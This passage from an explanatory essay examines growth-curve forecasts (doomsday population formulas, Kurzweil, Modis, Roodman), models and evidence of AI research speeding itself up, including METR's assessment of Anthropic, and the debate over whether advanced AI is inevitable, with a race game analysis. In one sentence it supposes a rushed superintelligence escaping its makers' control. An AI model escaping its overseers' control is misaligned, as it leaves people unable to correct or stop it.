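With t₀ at 2030 and τ at 32 years, the predicted population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030. The United Nations figure is already higher, but this does not clearly refute the prediction because Yakovenko used World Bank data, which run slightly lower.

A more serious difficulty is that the formula is symmetrical, so the population falls after the peak as quickly as it rose. It gives 5.8 billion people in 2062, a loss of 2.4 billion in 32 years. About 60 million people now die each year. Even if deaths rose to an average of 85 million a year, a decline that fast would allow only about 10 million births a year, compared with some 130 million today. The United Nations' main projection has the population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Yakovenko's formula fits the recent slowdown well, but its square root comes from a technique in quantum physics for keeping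 two curves from crossing, and nothing about families or mortality requires the decline to mirror the rise.

### Henry Adams's law of acceleration

Half a century before von Foerster, the historian Henry Adams put a date on the limit of human thought. In 1904 he pointed to the repeated doubling of coal output as evidence of a "law of acceleration". But growth with a constant doubling time is exponential and never reaches infinity, so he needed another rule to get a date. He supplied one in 1909 in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*.

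Adams divided history into phases and supposed that each lasted the square root of the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years led to a mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electrical phase would then last about 17 years and a final "ethereal" phase about 4, bringing thought to its limit in 1921. Adams allowed that the mechanical phase might last another century, which would move the limit to around 2025. Fisher and Severini quote his image of progress as "a straight line to infinity" by then.

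Adams's square-root rule fails because its result depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years. A real regularity in history would be the same in years or months. Adams was right that coal use and technology had been accelerating, but his dates came entirely from the square roots.

### Kurzweil's S-curves and Modis's ceilings

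Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is a more careful version of the same idea. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off. But he argues that before one technology is exhausted, another takes over and climbs higher. Computing went from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, while its price per calculation kept falling. Kurzweil extends this pattern back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to a singularity in the mid-2040s.

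His curve is exponential or somewhat faster, so it does not become infinite on any date. He uses "singularity" to mean the point when he expects machine intelligence to have far outgrown human intelligence and merged with it.

A chain of S-curves does not have to produce exponential growth. If each technology has a ceiling ten times higher than its predecessor's, and a new one takes over every ten years, the chain grows by about 26% a year. If each ceiling is higher only by a fixed amount, the chain approximates a straight line. If no successor appears, it levels off. Kurzweil's history of computing is good evidence that successors have appeared in that field, where there was a large market for them and a clear measure of progress, both of which are missing from the history of the universe.

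Theodore Modis, whom Fisher and Severini class as a weak sceptic, objected that such trends are the early part of a logistic curve. In a 2002 paper, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he combined thirteen lists of milestones in the history of life and technology and fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the intervals between them. He preferred the logistic curve, partly because it seemed more sensible. That curve implied that the pace of change had already peaked and would now decline. Kurzweil used Modis's combined list in 2005 as evidence that the pace would keep increasing.

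The list is weak evidence for either side. There is no agreed measure of complexity, and people who compile milestones know far more about recent centuries than about remote ones, which makes recent events look closer together.

Modis's method has had clearer tests elsewhere. The United States has passed his 72% ceiling for internet use, though that figure may have been about right for people going online with a home computer. Smartphones then offered a cheaper way to get online, which looks very much like one of Kurzweil's successor technologies. An earlier logistic forecast did worse. In 1920 the biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the population of the United States and found a ceiling of about 197 million. The country passed that in the 1960s and now has about 340 million people.

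These failures do not vindicate Kurzweil's law as a whole. They do show that "every exponential eventually levels off" is of little use without a reason to expect a particular ceiling. (The scores of Kurzweil's own dated predictions are a separate matter.)

### Roodman's model of the world economy

The economist David Roodman applied hyperbolic growth to world output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy. He took estimates of output over the past 12,000 years and fitted a growth law in which a larger economy can grow at a faster percentage rate. The reasoning, which resembles von Foerster's, is that more output supports more people, who have more ideas, which raise output further.

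Roodman improved on the 1960 approach by building random shocks into the growth law. The effects of shocks in one century carry over into the next, so the model produces a range of possible histories and futures rather than a single curve. In the median case, output becomes infinite in 2047.

He did not take that literally, since infinite output is impossible. He thought that if the long-run pattern continued, the economy might greatly accelerate again, most plausibly through AI. But he also took the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable. When he let production use up natural resources in the model, output could rise explosively and then collapse. He concluded that the range of credible futures is wide, which is a much weaker claim than a date and seems a better use of such a model.

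The hyperbola is a useful description of history because it fits growth that was much faster at the end of several thousand years than at the beginning, which no single exponential can do. But it has the same weakness as the population curve. Much of the acceleration came from growth in the number of people, and that growth stopped accelerating decades ago.

### How to choose between curves

Different families of curve can look nearly identical for a long time. In logistic growth, the percentage rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the population has filled. At 5% of the ceiling, growth is only 5% below its initial rate. If the ceiling were twice as high, growth would be 2.5% below it. Few historical records are accurate enough to distinguish the two cases. A hyperbola is also hard to recognise centuries before it reaches infinity. With 500 years left, its growth rate is 0.20%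 a year, and fifty years later it is only 0.22%.

Even within one family of curves, changing one constant can compensate for changing another. Yakovenko describes an earlier study in which Johansen and Sornette fitted population data up to 2000 with infinity set at 2030, 2040 or 2050, which required exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. *Doomsday* put the error in its exponent at only 0.009, but that figure assumes the formula is correct and covers only the scatter of the data around it. The interactive page *End of the world in 2026?* gives a reasonably good fit with an exponent of 1.17 and a date around 2100.

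Logistic curves can also fit the same history. Marchetti, Ausubel and Meyer applied them to fertility, life expectancy and total population. A forecast must at least fit past data well, but several incompatible forecasts can do so, as with the linear and exponential fits to energy use.

Evidence about what produces growth can rule out part of a growth curve in advance. A population grows by births minus deaths, and in 1960 the world had roughly 35 births a year for every 1,000 people. Even if nobody had died, that birth rate would have allowed growth of only 3.5% a year, which the doomsday formula passes in about 1998. With 50 births per 1,000, about as many as whole countries have sustained, and still no deaths, the limit would be 5%, which the formula passes in about 2007. Demographers could therefore have ruled out the curve's last two decades in 1960, although they could not have predicted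 from this that growth would slow in the 1970s.

Knowing the mechanism does not settle the distant future either. In *The Future Has No Data*, Gilman (2026) argues that any population projection beyond a generation or so must assume what women not yet born will decide about having children, and calls such projections ideological. Gilman is right that they depend on this assumption. Demographers can forecast twenty years ahead fairly well because most of the mothers are already alive and their recent choices are on record, but a forecast for 2100 has no such foundation. Still, "ideological" is too strong for a projection that states its assumptions and tests others.

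The same approach works for technology. For a chain of S-curves, the relevant evidence is whether a successor already works in a laboratory and whether anyone has a reason to pay for it. For a predicted ceiling, it is what holds back the remaining users, because a high price can fall but a physical limit cannot. In Roodman's loop, the link to check is whether higher output leads to more people. It did for most of history, when richer societies could feed more children, but the link has since reversed as richer countries have had smaller families. Explosive growth would now require a source of additional ideas other than a larger population.

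## AI research that speeds itself up

AI could be a source of ideas if it can do research. When the research is about AI itself, each improvement might help produce the next one. Most forecasts of superintelligence depend on this feedback loop. Forecasters use "takeoff" for the period in which the loop would carry AI from roughly human level to far beyond it.

### From Good to *AI 2027*

In 1965, I. J. Good described how AI research could speed itself up. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

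Good's argument gives a reason to think each machine could improve on the last, but no reason to think the improvements would come faster each time. Suppose each generation thinks 10% faster than the one before, but the next improvement always takes twice as much thought. Progress would then slow down, however clever the machines became.

In a 1993 essay, Vernor Vinge gave a reason to expect rapid progress. He argued that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads, while natural selection works by trial and error over many generations. Vinge expected greater-than-human minds to bring a similar jump in speed, and said he would be surprised if they appeared before 2005 or after 2030. The comparison makes a large jump easier to imagine, but it doesn't show how quickly research problems get harder.

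Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) put dates on this loop in *AI 2027*. In their scenario, AI makes a fictional company's progress on algorithms 50% faster in early 2026. The company has AI that outdoes the best programmers by March 2027, AI that outdoes the best AI researchers by August, and superintelligence by the end of the year. They presented this as one of many possible futures. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

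### Which milestones must come in order

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, now forecasts a slightly different series of milestones:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
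| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI is better than the best humans by a wide margin at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Most of the milestones' order follows from their definitions, as with Kardashev's power thresholds, so we can know without evidence that the later ones will not come first. AI research involves a lot of programming, so AI that can replace the researchers can almost certainly replace the programmers too. TED-AI must beat experts at tasks that include AI research, so it can hardly come before SAR. ASI must meet a higher standard than TED-AI on the same tasks.

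The definitions allow two milestones to arrive together, and they do not guarantee that the later ones will arrive at all. The claim that AI will master AI research well before the rest of expert work is a prediction. AI might outdo lawyers, doctors and engineers first, in which case SAR and TED-AI would arrive at about the same time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, predicts that one milestone will bring about the next, because a company with SAR can use it to build better AI and so quickly reach TED-AI. He adds that self-improvement has no single starting moment, since people would drop out of the process gradually. How quickly one milestone would follow another depends on how much progress a given amount of research produces.

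### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the performance of AI software, meaning how much useful work it can do on a fixed set of chips. Let E be all the research effort that has gone into improving it so far. If every doubling of E produces r doublings of A, then in suitable units

A = E^r

In the simplest model, AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Doubling A therefore doubles the amount of research done each month. But each doubling of A also requires E to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. The AI supplies that effort twice as fast, so the time needed changes by a factor of

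2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. All the doublings together then take about nine times as long as the first, so the formula reaches infinity on a specific date, as the doomsday equation did. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the work and getting better at it. At the dividing line, r = 1, growth is exponential.

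The next table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 1.3 years |

An r above 1 is not enough to produce an explosion in the everyday sense. At r = 1.2, a thousandfold improvement takes about three years instead of five, which is fast but much slower than a takeoff lasting weeks. The value of r would also change over time, since software must eventually approach the best that a given set of chips can do.

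### Estimates of r

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated in 2025 that r would be between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI took over AI research, with a middle value of 1.2. As the table shows, the same thousandfold improvement could take nine thousand years at the low end of that range or fifteen months at the high end. They estimated about a 60% chance that such a takeoff would fit more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten.

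Forethought started its middle value from an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch had put r at about 1.4 for computer vision by comparing gains in training efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Forethought raised this figure because efficiency is only one way AI software improves. It then lowered the figure because the number of chips had grown throughout the period Epoch studied, while the simple model assumes no such growth.

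Epoch's estimates of r for other kinds of software varied, and its estimate for the chess program Stockfish was about 0.8. Nobody has a good count of research effort in any of these fields, and a researcher in 2012 may not be equivalent to one in 2022. The estimates make r > 1 a reasonable guess, but a forecaster who treats it as established claims much more than the data supports.

### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

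AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued at Epoch in 2025 that this need would prevent automated researchers from speeding up progress very much by themselves. If every chip is already running experiments, having ten times as many researchers may mostly make each of them wait longer to run their own.

How much limited computing power constrains AI research depends on how well research labour can substitute for it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally to begin with and the number of chips stays fixed. If the elasticity is 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double the pace of research. If it is 0.83, the limit is 32 times the original pace. At 1 or above there is no limit, though the gains from extra labour may still be small.

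Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips in 2025, using spending data from four AI companies. Their main model put it at about 2.6, which means labour could replace chips fairly easily. When they assumed that useful experiments must be about as large as the biggest current models, the estimate fell to roughly zero, which means labour and chips had to grow together. The same data can therefore support either conclusion, depending on how large an experiment needs to be.

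In reply to the bottleneck argument, Davidson says that better researchers would choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. He also points out that training runs have grown faster than companies' total computing power, so companies can run fewer full-sized experiments than before, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is a good argument against a strict bottleneck today, but it is weaker evidence about a company whose research labour has suddenly grown a hundredfold.

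Even a mild dependence on chips changes the condition for acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With the chips fixed, doubling the AI labour raises research effort by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If r measures the return on labour and chips together, progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Forethought's estimate of 1.2 already includes a reduction for fixed chips, so its threshold is still 1. Forecasters who compare estimates of r without checking which inputs they count can therefore predict an explosion when the estimate implies a slowdown, or the reverse.

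Training time also limits how quickly AI research can speed itself up. A company usually has to train a new model before it can benefit fully from a better training method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added this step to their forecasting model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and found that it made very fast takeoffs less likely.

### Anthropic's faster progress

Until recently, the evidence on this feedback loop came mostly from models and from other kinds of software. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) noted that in some economic models many years of progress happened within months, but that researchers disagreed considerably. In late 2026, outsiders got their first detailed look inside a leading AI company.

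For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. They also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

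The published estimate relies on an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) observes that the publicly released models could be consistent with a single jump and no lasting change of pace, but the unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

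Some acceleration at Anthropic therefore seems likely, though its size is uncertain. The cause is harder for outsiders to judge because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for the 80% figure.

Faster AI progress could have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations for an earlier burst of progress at Anthropic and thought a larger model was a more plausible cause than a feedback loop. Mowshowitz reports that by November Todd was extrapolating Anthropic's data to nearly full automation of its research by the end of 2027. METR thinks that causes other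 than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the change.

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

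1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half and only software has sped up, software progress must have tripled for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
2. Software progress in turn requires both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the experiments have not increased, labour must have grown by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
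3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure today may be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff estimate that AI speeds up their work by a factor of about twelve. But people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

Tadepalli disputes the assumption that experiments did not increase. When researchers become more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because a company can use the additional chips for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, tripling software progress takes 7.4 times as much labour if computing power for experiments stays the same, but three times as much if that computing power also triples. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

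That conclusion depends on how many chips Anthropic actually gave its researchers. This is the most important missing number, and an argument from incentives cannot establish it. If Cotra's assumption is correct, AI has already more than doubled the pace of software progress without additional experiments, which would rule out the strictest versions of the bottleneck. If Tadepalli is right, the loop still needs a growing supply of chips, which someone has to decide to buy.

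### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished research tasks without help. In October, they finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

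These percentages measure how much of the work AI can do alone, not how much faster research goes. If AI did half of a project instantly, the project would still take half as long as before, because people would do the other half at the old pace. The figures also cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Researchers may have become better at choosing tasks that suit the agents, which would exaggerate the improvement since March, or they may have started to trust the agents with harder tasks, which would hide some of it.

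AI writes over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to the safety report for the lab's Gemini 4 Argon model, cited in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from nearly 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how much research it has automated.

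In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He used the term broadly to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI can contribute a great deal this way without speeding up progress, because if ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help just to maintain its old pace. Neither his remark nor the figures on code show whether the lab's progress has accelerated.

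METR's figure for all developers together is lower than the figure for Anthropic, but this may not mean that other companies have accelerated less. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

### Why a faster pace does not settle r

Suppose METR is exactly right and AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. It would be natural to conclude that r is greater than 1, but this does not follow. In the simple model, the growth rate of software performance is

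r × (research effort this year / total research effort so far)

If AI suddenly doubles this year's effort, the growth rate doubles too, whether r is 0.8 or 1.2, because r cancels out when the new rate is divided by the old one.

The extra research adds to the total, so the same yearly effort produces a smaller percentage gain each year. To keep up the faster pace, AI has to keep adding more and more effort. If r is above 1, improvements in software supply enough of that effort for the pace to keep rising. If r is below 1, the pace falls back unless the company adds people or chips.

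Even if AI already did all the research, an r of 0.8 would be hard to distinguish from an r of 1.2 at first. After one doubling of performance, the next would take about a third longer at the lower value. METR's interval for the change of pace, from 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to detect that difference. Anyone extrapolating from the report must therefore assume something about r or future trends. Cotra's suggestion that superintelligence could be a year away holds only if the acceleration compounds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect SAR in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

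To estimate r directly, a company would have to record how much labour and computing power went into each of several doublings of software performance. Anthropic may have some of this information. The most relevant published finding is from METR, whose staff found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

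## The argument that nobody can hold a technology back

AI research can speed itself up only while companies pay for the chips and governments allow the work. A common reply is that this makes no practical difference, because if one company or country stops, another will carry on. Vernor Vinge relied on this idea in his 1993 essay, which argued, as Fisher and Severini point out, that superintelligence would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to build it first.

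### Mechanize's argument

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, have made this argument in the most detail. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, which eventually reaches the bottom whatever barriers people put in its way. All three founders came from Epoch AI, as Fortune reported. Barnett and Erdil had argued there that limited computing power would slow automated research, so their belief in inevitability does not depend on a fast takeoff.

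Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every technology depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses. Physics and these dependencies fix which technologies are possible and roughly the order in which they appear.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, someone soon invents the technology, and separate societies with the same problem tend to reach the same solution.
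3. People can do without a technology that has a good substitute. But if it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages that nothing else provides, those who adopt it pull ahead, and attempts to prevent it fail.
4. AI that replaces workers entirely is such a technology. A person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, but a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.
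5. Someone will therefore build it, and a developer who abstains changes only who does so and when.

Barnett and colleagues claim that technologies will arrive, that they will arrive in a set order, and that nobody has a choice about this, but they give no date. Delay changes when a technology arrives, redirection changes its form or what arrives alongside it, and prevention means it never arrives. Barnett and colleagues concede that delay is possible but deny that redirection or prevention is.

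### Whether the same inventions always appear

The dependencies in step 1 are real, but they leave a lot open. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, accepts that nobody could have invented the internet before the Industrial Revolution. But people at a given level of technology can still choose what to work on next. They do not need bigger arrows before they can make bigger shields. (Drago also has a commercial interest, as co-founder of a company that builds AI to assist individual people.)

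For step 2, Barnett and colleagues cite simultaneous inventions such as the telephone, and similarities between Spain and the Aztec Empire, which had developed separately for over 10,000 years. They list the wheel among the things distant civilisations invented independently. Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but people could have pushed carts, and the Incas, who had llamas, used them to carry goods rather than pull carts. Drago's other examples include Roman concrete, which builders forgot how to make for nearly two thousand years.

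These cases refute the claim that societies reliably adopt the best solution once it becomes possible. They are weaker evidence against the argument about AI, because AI companies have rivals and watch them closely. The Aztecs had no neighbours with carts, so they did not fall behind any rival by going without them.

How soon an invention follows also depends on which prerequisites one counts. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before the company trained it. By 2020 OpenAI had good evidence that larger models worked better, so it was mainly waiting for chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely points out in *Human-level AI is not inevitable* (The Guardian, 2025) that the computing power for an earlier model, GPT-2, existed more than a decade before anyone used it that way, because people did not know whether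 it was worth doing. Google researchers published the design behind GPT-2 only in 2017, and OpenAI released the model in 2019. The short gap before GPT-4 is therefore poor evidence about technologies whose value is still uncertain.

### Whether people can create a substitute

Drago objects that step 3 weakens step 2. Step 2 was that inventions appear almost spontaneously, but step 3 treats only those with a decisive advantage as unstoppable. That is true, but the narrower claim is more plausible, and it is enough for the argument about AI.

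A better objection is that people can create substitutes. Barnett and colleagues think nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal, oil and gas could do the same work. Drago replies that fossil fuels once had no good substitute either, but governments and investors supported renewable energy until it could compete on price. Whether a technology has a substitute can therefore depend on policy. This is the most successful reply to step 3, although the example also shows how slow redirection can be, since fossil fuels still supply 82% of the world's energy, according to Lovely.

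Instead of full automation, Drago proposes AI that helps people do their jobs, including assistants trained on one person's knowledge and very powerful tools for narrow fields. Drago argued in October 2025 that such tools were already more useful than autonomous agents, and that having many individual customers would help their makers improve them quickly. Their lead in usefulness has shrunk as agents have learned to finish longer tasks alone. Step 4 also raises a problem that Drago does not fully answer. Once a machine can do a whole job as well as a person using AI, it is hard to see why an employer would keep paying the person, unless customers or laws require someone to be involved. Drago admits that the plan is not guaranteed to work.

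### Technologies people have held back

Drago also calls Mechanize's position unfalsifiable. Whenever people give up a technology, defenders of the position can conclude that the technology never offered a decisive advantage. The solution is to judge the size of the advantage separately from whether people gave the technology up. Researchers at AI Impacts use the term "resisted technological temptation" for a valuable technology that people could develop but don't. The table compares some candidates.

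| Technology | What people gave up | How long restraint has lasted | Resemblance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Little that would help a country or company compete | Over a decade since it became feasible | Weak |
| Supersonic airliners | About half the flying time on long routes, at a much higher cost | No passenger service since 2003 | Weak |
| Nuclear power | A large source of low-carbon electricity | Decades in some countries | Moderate |
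| Recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms) | Research with great medical value | Two years at most, then regulation | Moderate |
| Nuclear weapons | A military advantage with no equivalent | Decades in most countries | Fairly strong |

Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning is a counterexample, but say that any competitive advantage from it would take decades or centuries to appear. They are right that this delay makes cloning a poor guide to AI. People have gone without cloning for only one generation, and hardly anyone had a strong reason to want it.

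Supersonic airliners are also weak evidence that governments can hold a technology back, because cost explains much of their failure. Congress stopped funding an American model in 1971, and regulators banned civil supersonic flight over US land in 1973. The British and French Concorde still crossed the Atlantic until 2003, but it burned so much fuel that few airlines wanted it. Ordinary jets were a slower but far cheaper substitute.

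Nuclear power shows that public fear can hold back a valuable technology for decades, though more in some countries than in others. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France gets most of its electricity from nuclear plants. Countries that chose not to use nuclear power could still get electricity from other fuels or imports.

Recombinant DNA had much greater scientific value and no good substitute. In 1974 biologists called for a halt to some experiments because they feared creating dangerous organisms, and then resumed them under safety rules. Lovely counts this as successful restraint. The delay made the research safer, but genetic engineering went ahead, and by 1982 it was supplying patients with insulin.

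Both sides cite nuclear weapons as evidence. Barnett and colleagues stress that many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts. Lovely replies that governments abandoned most of the roughly three dozen nuclear programmes, and that the number of warheads is now less than 20% of its 1986 peak. Nine countries have the weapons today, far fewer than many analysts expected in the 1960s. Governments can therefore refuse even a very powerful technology, although many of those that did so were relying on an ally's weapons. But this restraint has only limited the number of countries with the bomb, and few people would say superintelligence had been prevented if nine companies or countries built it.

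None of these cases involves a technology that promised a large, quick gain, had no substitute, and that everyone has still gone without for a long time. They therefore don't refute Step 3 as a claim about prevention, though the evidence is thin. Such technologies are rare, and nobody can measure the value of one that people stopped before it was developed, so the historical record probably favours Mechanize's side.

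Mechanize's examples of failed restraint are less relevant than they look. Catholic monarchies could not contain the printing press, Britain could not keep its industrial machinery from smugglers, and the United States gave up trying to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. In each case a government was trying to stop the spread of a technology that already existed. Training an advanced AI model takes huge numbers of chips from a handful of suppliers. Lovely suggests that governments could use this dependence to halt unsafe training runs, with a threshold such as $100 million that would affect only the largest developers. That looks feasible for a while, but the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved. A finished model is much easier to copy than a power station, so restraint is more likely to work before training than after it.

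### What a delay is worth

In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts much of technological determinism. Rice farming, for example, requires shared irrigation and so tends to produce a different society from wheat farming. But Keller notes that much of the world's water has not flowed to the bottom of a valley. Some is in lakes high above the sea, and some has been frozen for over a million years. A society can similarly resist incentives for a long time, as the Amish have.

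Keller's more important point is that people are affected by how an outcome comes about, as well as by the outcome itself. Britain was probably going to lose its empire, but the United States fought a war for independence, Canada and Australia separated gradually, and the partition of India displaced millions. Even if full automation is certain, it could arrive before or after governments have prepared for it, and under democratic or authoritarian control. This refutes the suggestion in step 5 that a developer who abstains changes nothing important. Lovely similarly argues that it matters whether human-level AI arrives in five, 20 or 100 years.

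Delay also does harm. Keller worries about people who will die waiting for technologies such as self-driving cars, and does not want the United States to stop AI progress on its own. Barnett and colleagues think that the benefits of full automation, including longer lives, will probably far outweigh its drawbacks. But earlier in 2025, in an article that Drago quotes, Barnett had estimated a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize answers that governments will redistribute the wealth. That may be right, but redistribution depends on a political choice and takes time to prepare.

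Drago and Lovely both ask why anyone would try to persuade or recruit people for something inevitable, and the Mechanize essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. Their question doesn't show an inconsistency, because someone who is sure that others will build a technology can still hire people to build it first. But it would be odd to hire people to speed up the work while believing that its timing hardly matters.

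### How the belief can make itself true

Expecting others to carry on can itself cause a race. Suppose two AI developers must each decide whether to restrain themselves or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows the payoffs to one developer, and the other faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. The expected payoffs are

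restrain: 4p

race: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint has the higher expected payoff when 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p, the probability that the rival restrains, must be above 2/3. A developer who thinks the rival is 70% likely to restrain expects 2.8 from restraint and 2.7 from racing. At 60%, the developer expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing.

Suppose each developer starts out 70% sure that the other will hold back, and then both read a persuasive essay about how nobody ever holds a valuable technology back. If their estimates drop to 60%, both race. Each gets a payoff of 2 instead of 4, and each sees the other racing, which appears to confirm the essay. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because both sides would hold back if they were sure enough of each other.

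If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the result is different. The expected payoff from racing becomes

5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p

This is greater than 4p for every possible p, so both developers race whatever they believe, although both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance doesn't help. The developers would have to change the payoffs. For example, an agreement that imposes a penalty of 2 on anyone who races alone would restore the first game. Such an agreement needs inspections, since a penalty has no effect if nobody detects the cheating. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons.

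The dispute over inevitability is partly about which of these games AI developers are playing. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world economy will put a high value on racing while others hold back, whereas someone who thinks a rushed superintelligence would escape its makers' control will put a low value on it. The number of developers also matters. If a developer has five rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five hold back is 59%.

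A mistaken belief can start a race. Lovely notes that the United States built the atomic bomb partly because its leaders wrongly thought Germany was ahead. The historian Philip Zelikow doubts that anyone was otherwise certain to build one. His doubt seems too strong, given how much physicists in several countries already knew, but a bomb built later, in peacetime, could have had a very different history.

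Spending can have a similar effect. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev discuss an earlier analysis of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable. According to that analysis, promises about AI lead to investments that require returns, which creates a form of lock-in. Oldenburg and Papyshev go too far when they add that campaigners against existential risk also treat AI's path as predetermined, because the group they chose to represent this view calls for an international halt.

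The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that talk of inevitability helps companies raise money and gives governments an excuse not to regulate. Its account of who benefits is persuasive, but a claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it. Its example from the 1980s is more useful as evidence. Fear of Japan helped persuade the US government to spend a billion dollars on an ambitious AI programme that failed, and Japan did not reach its goal either.

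### Restraint in 2026

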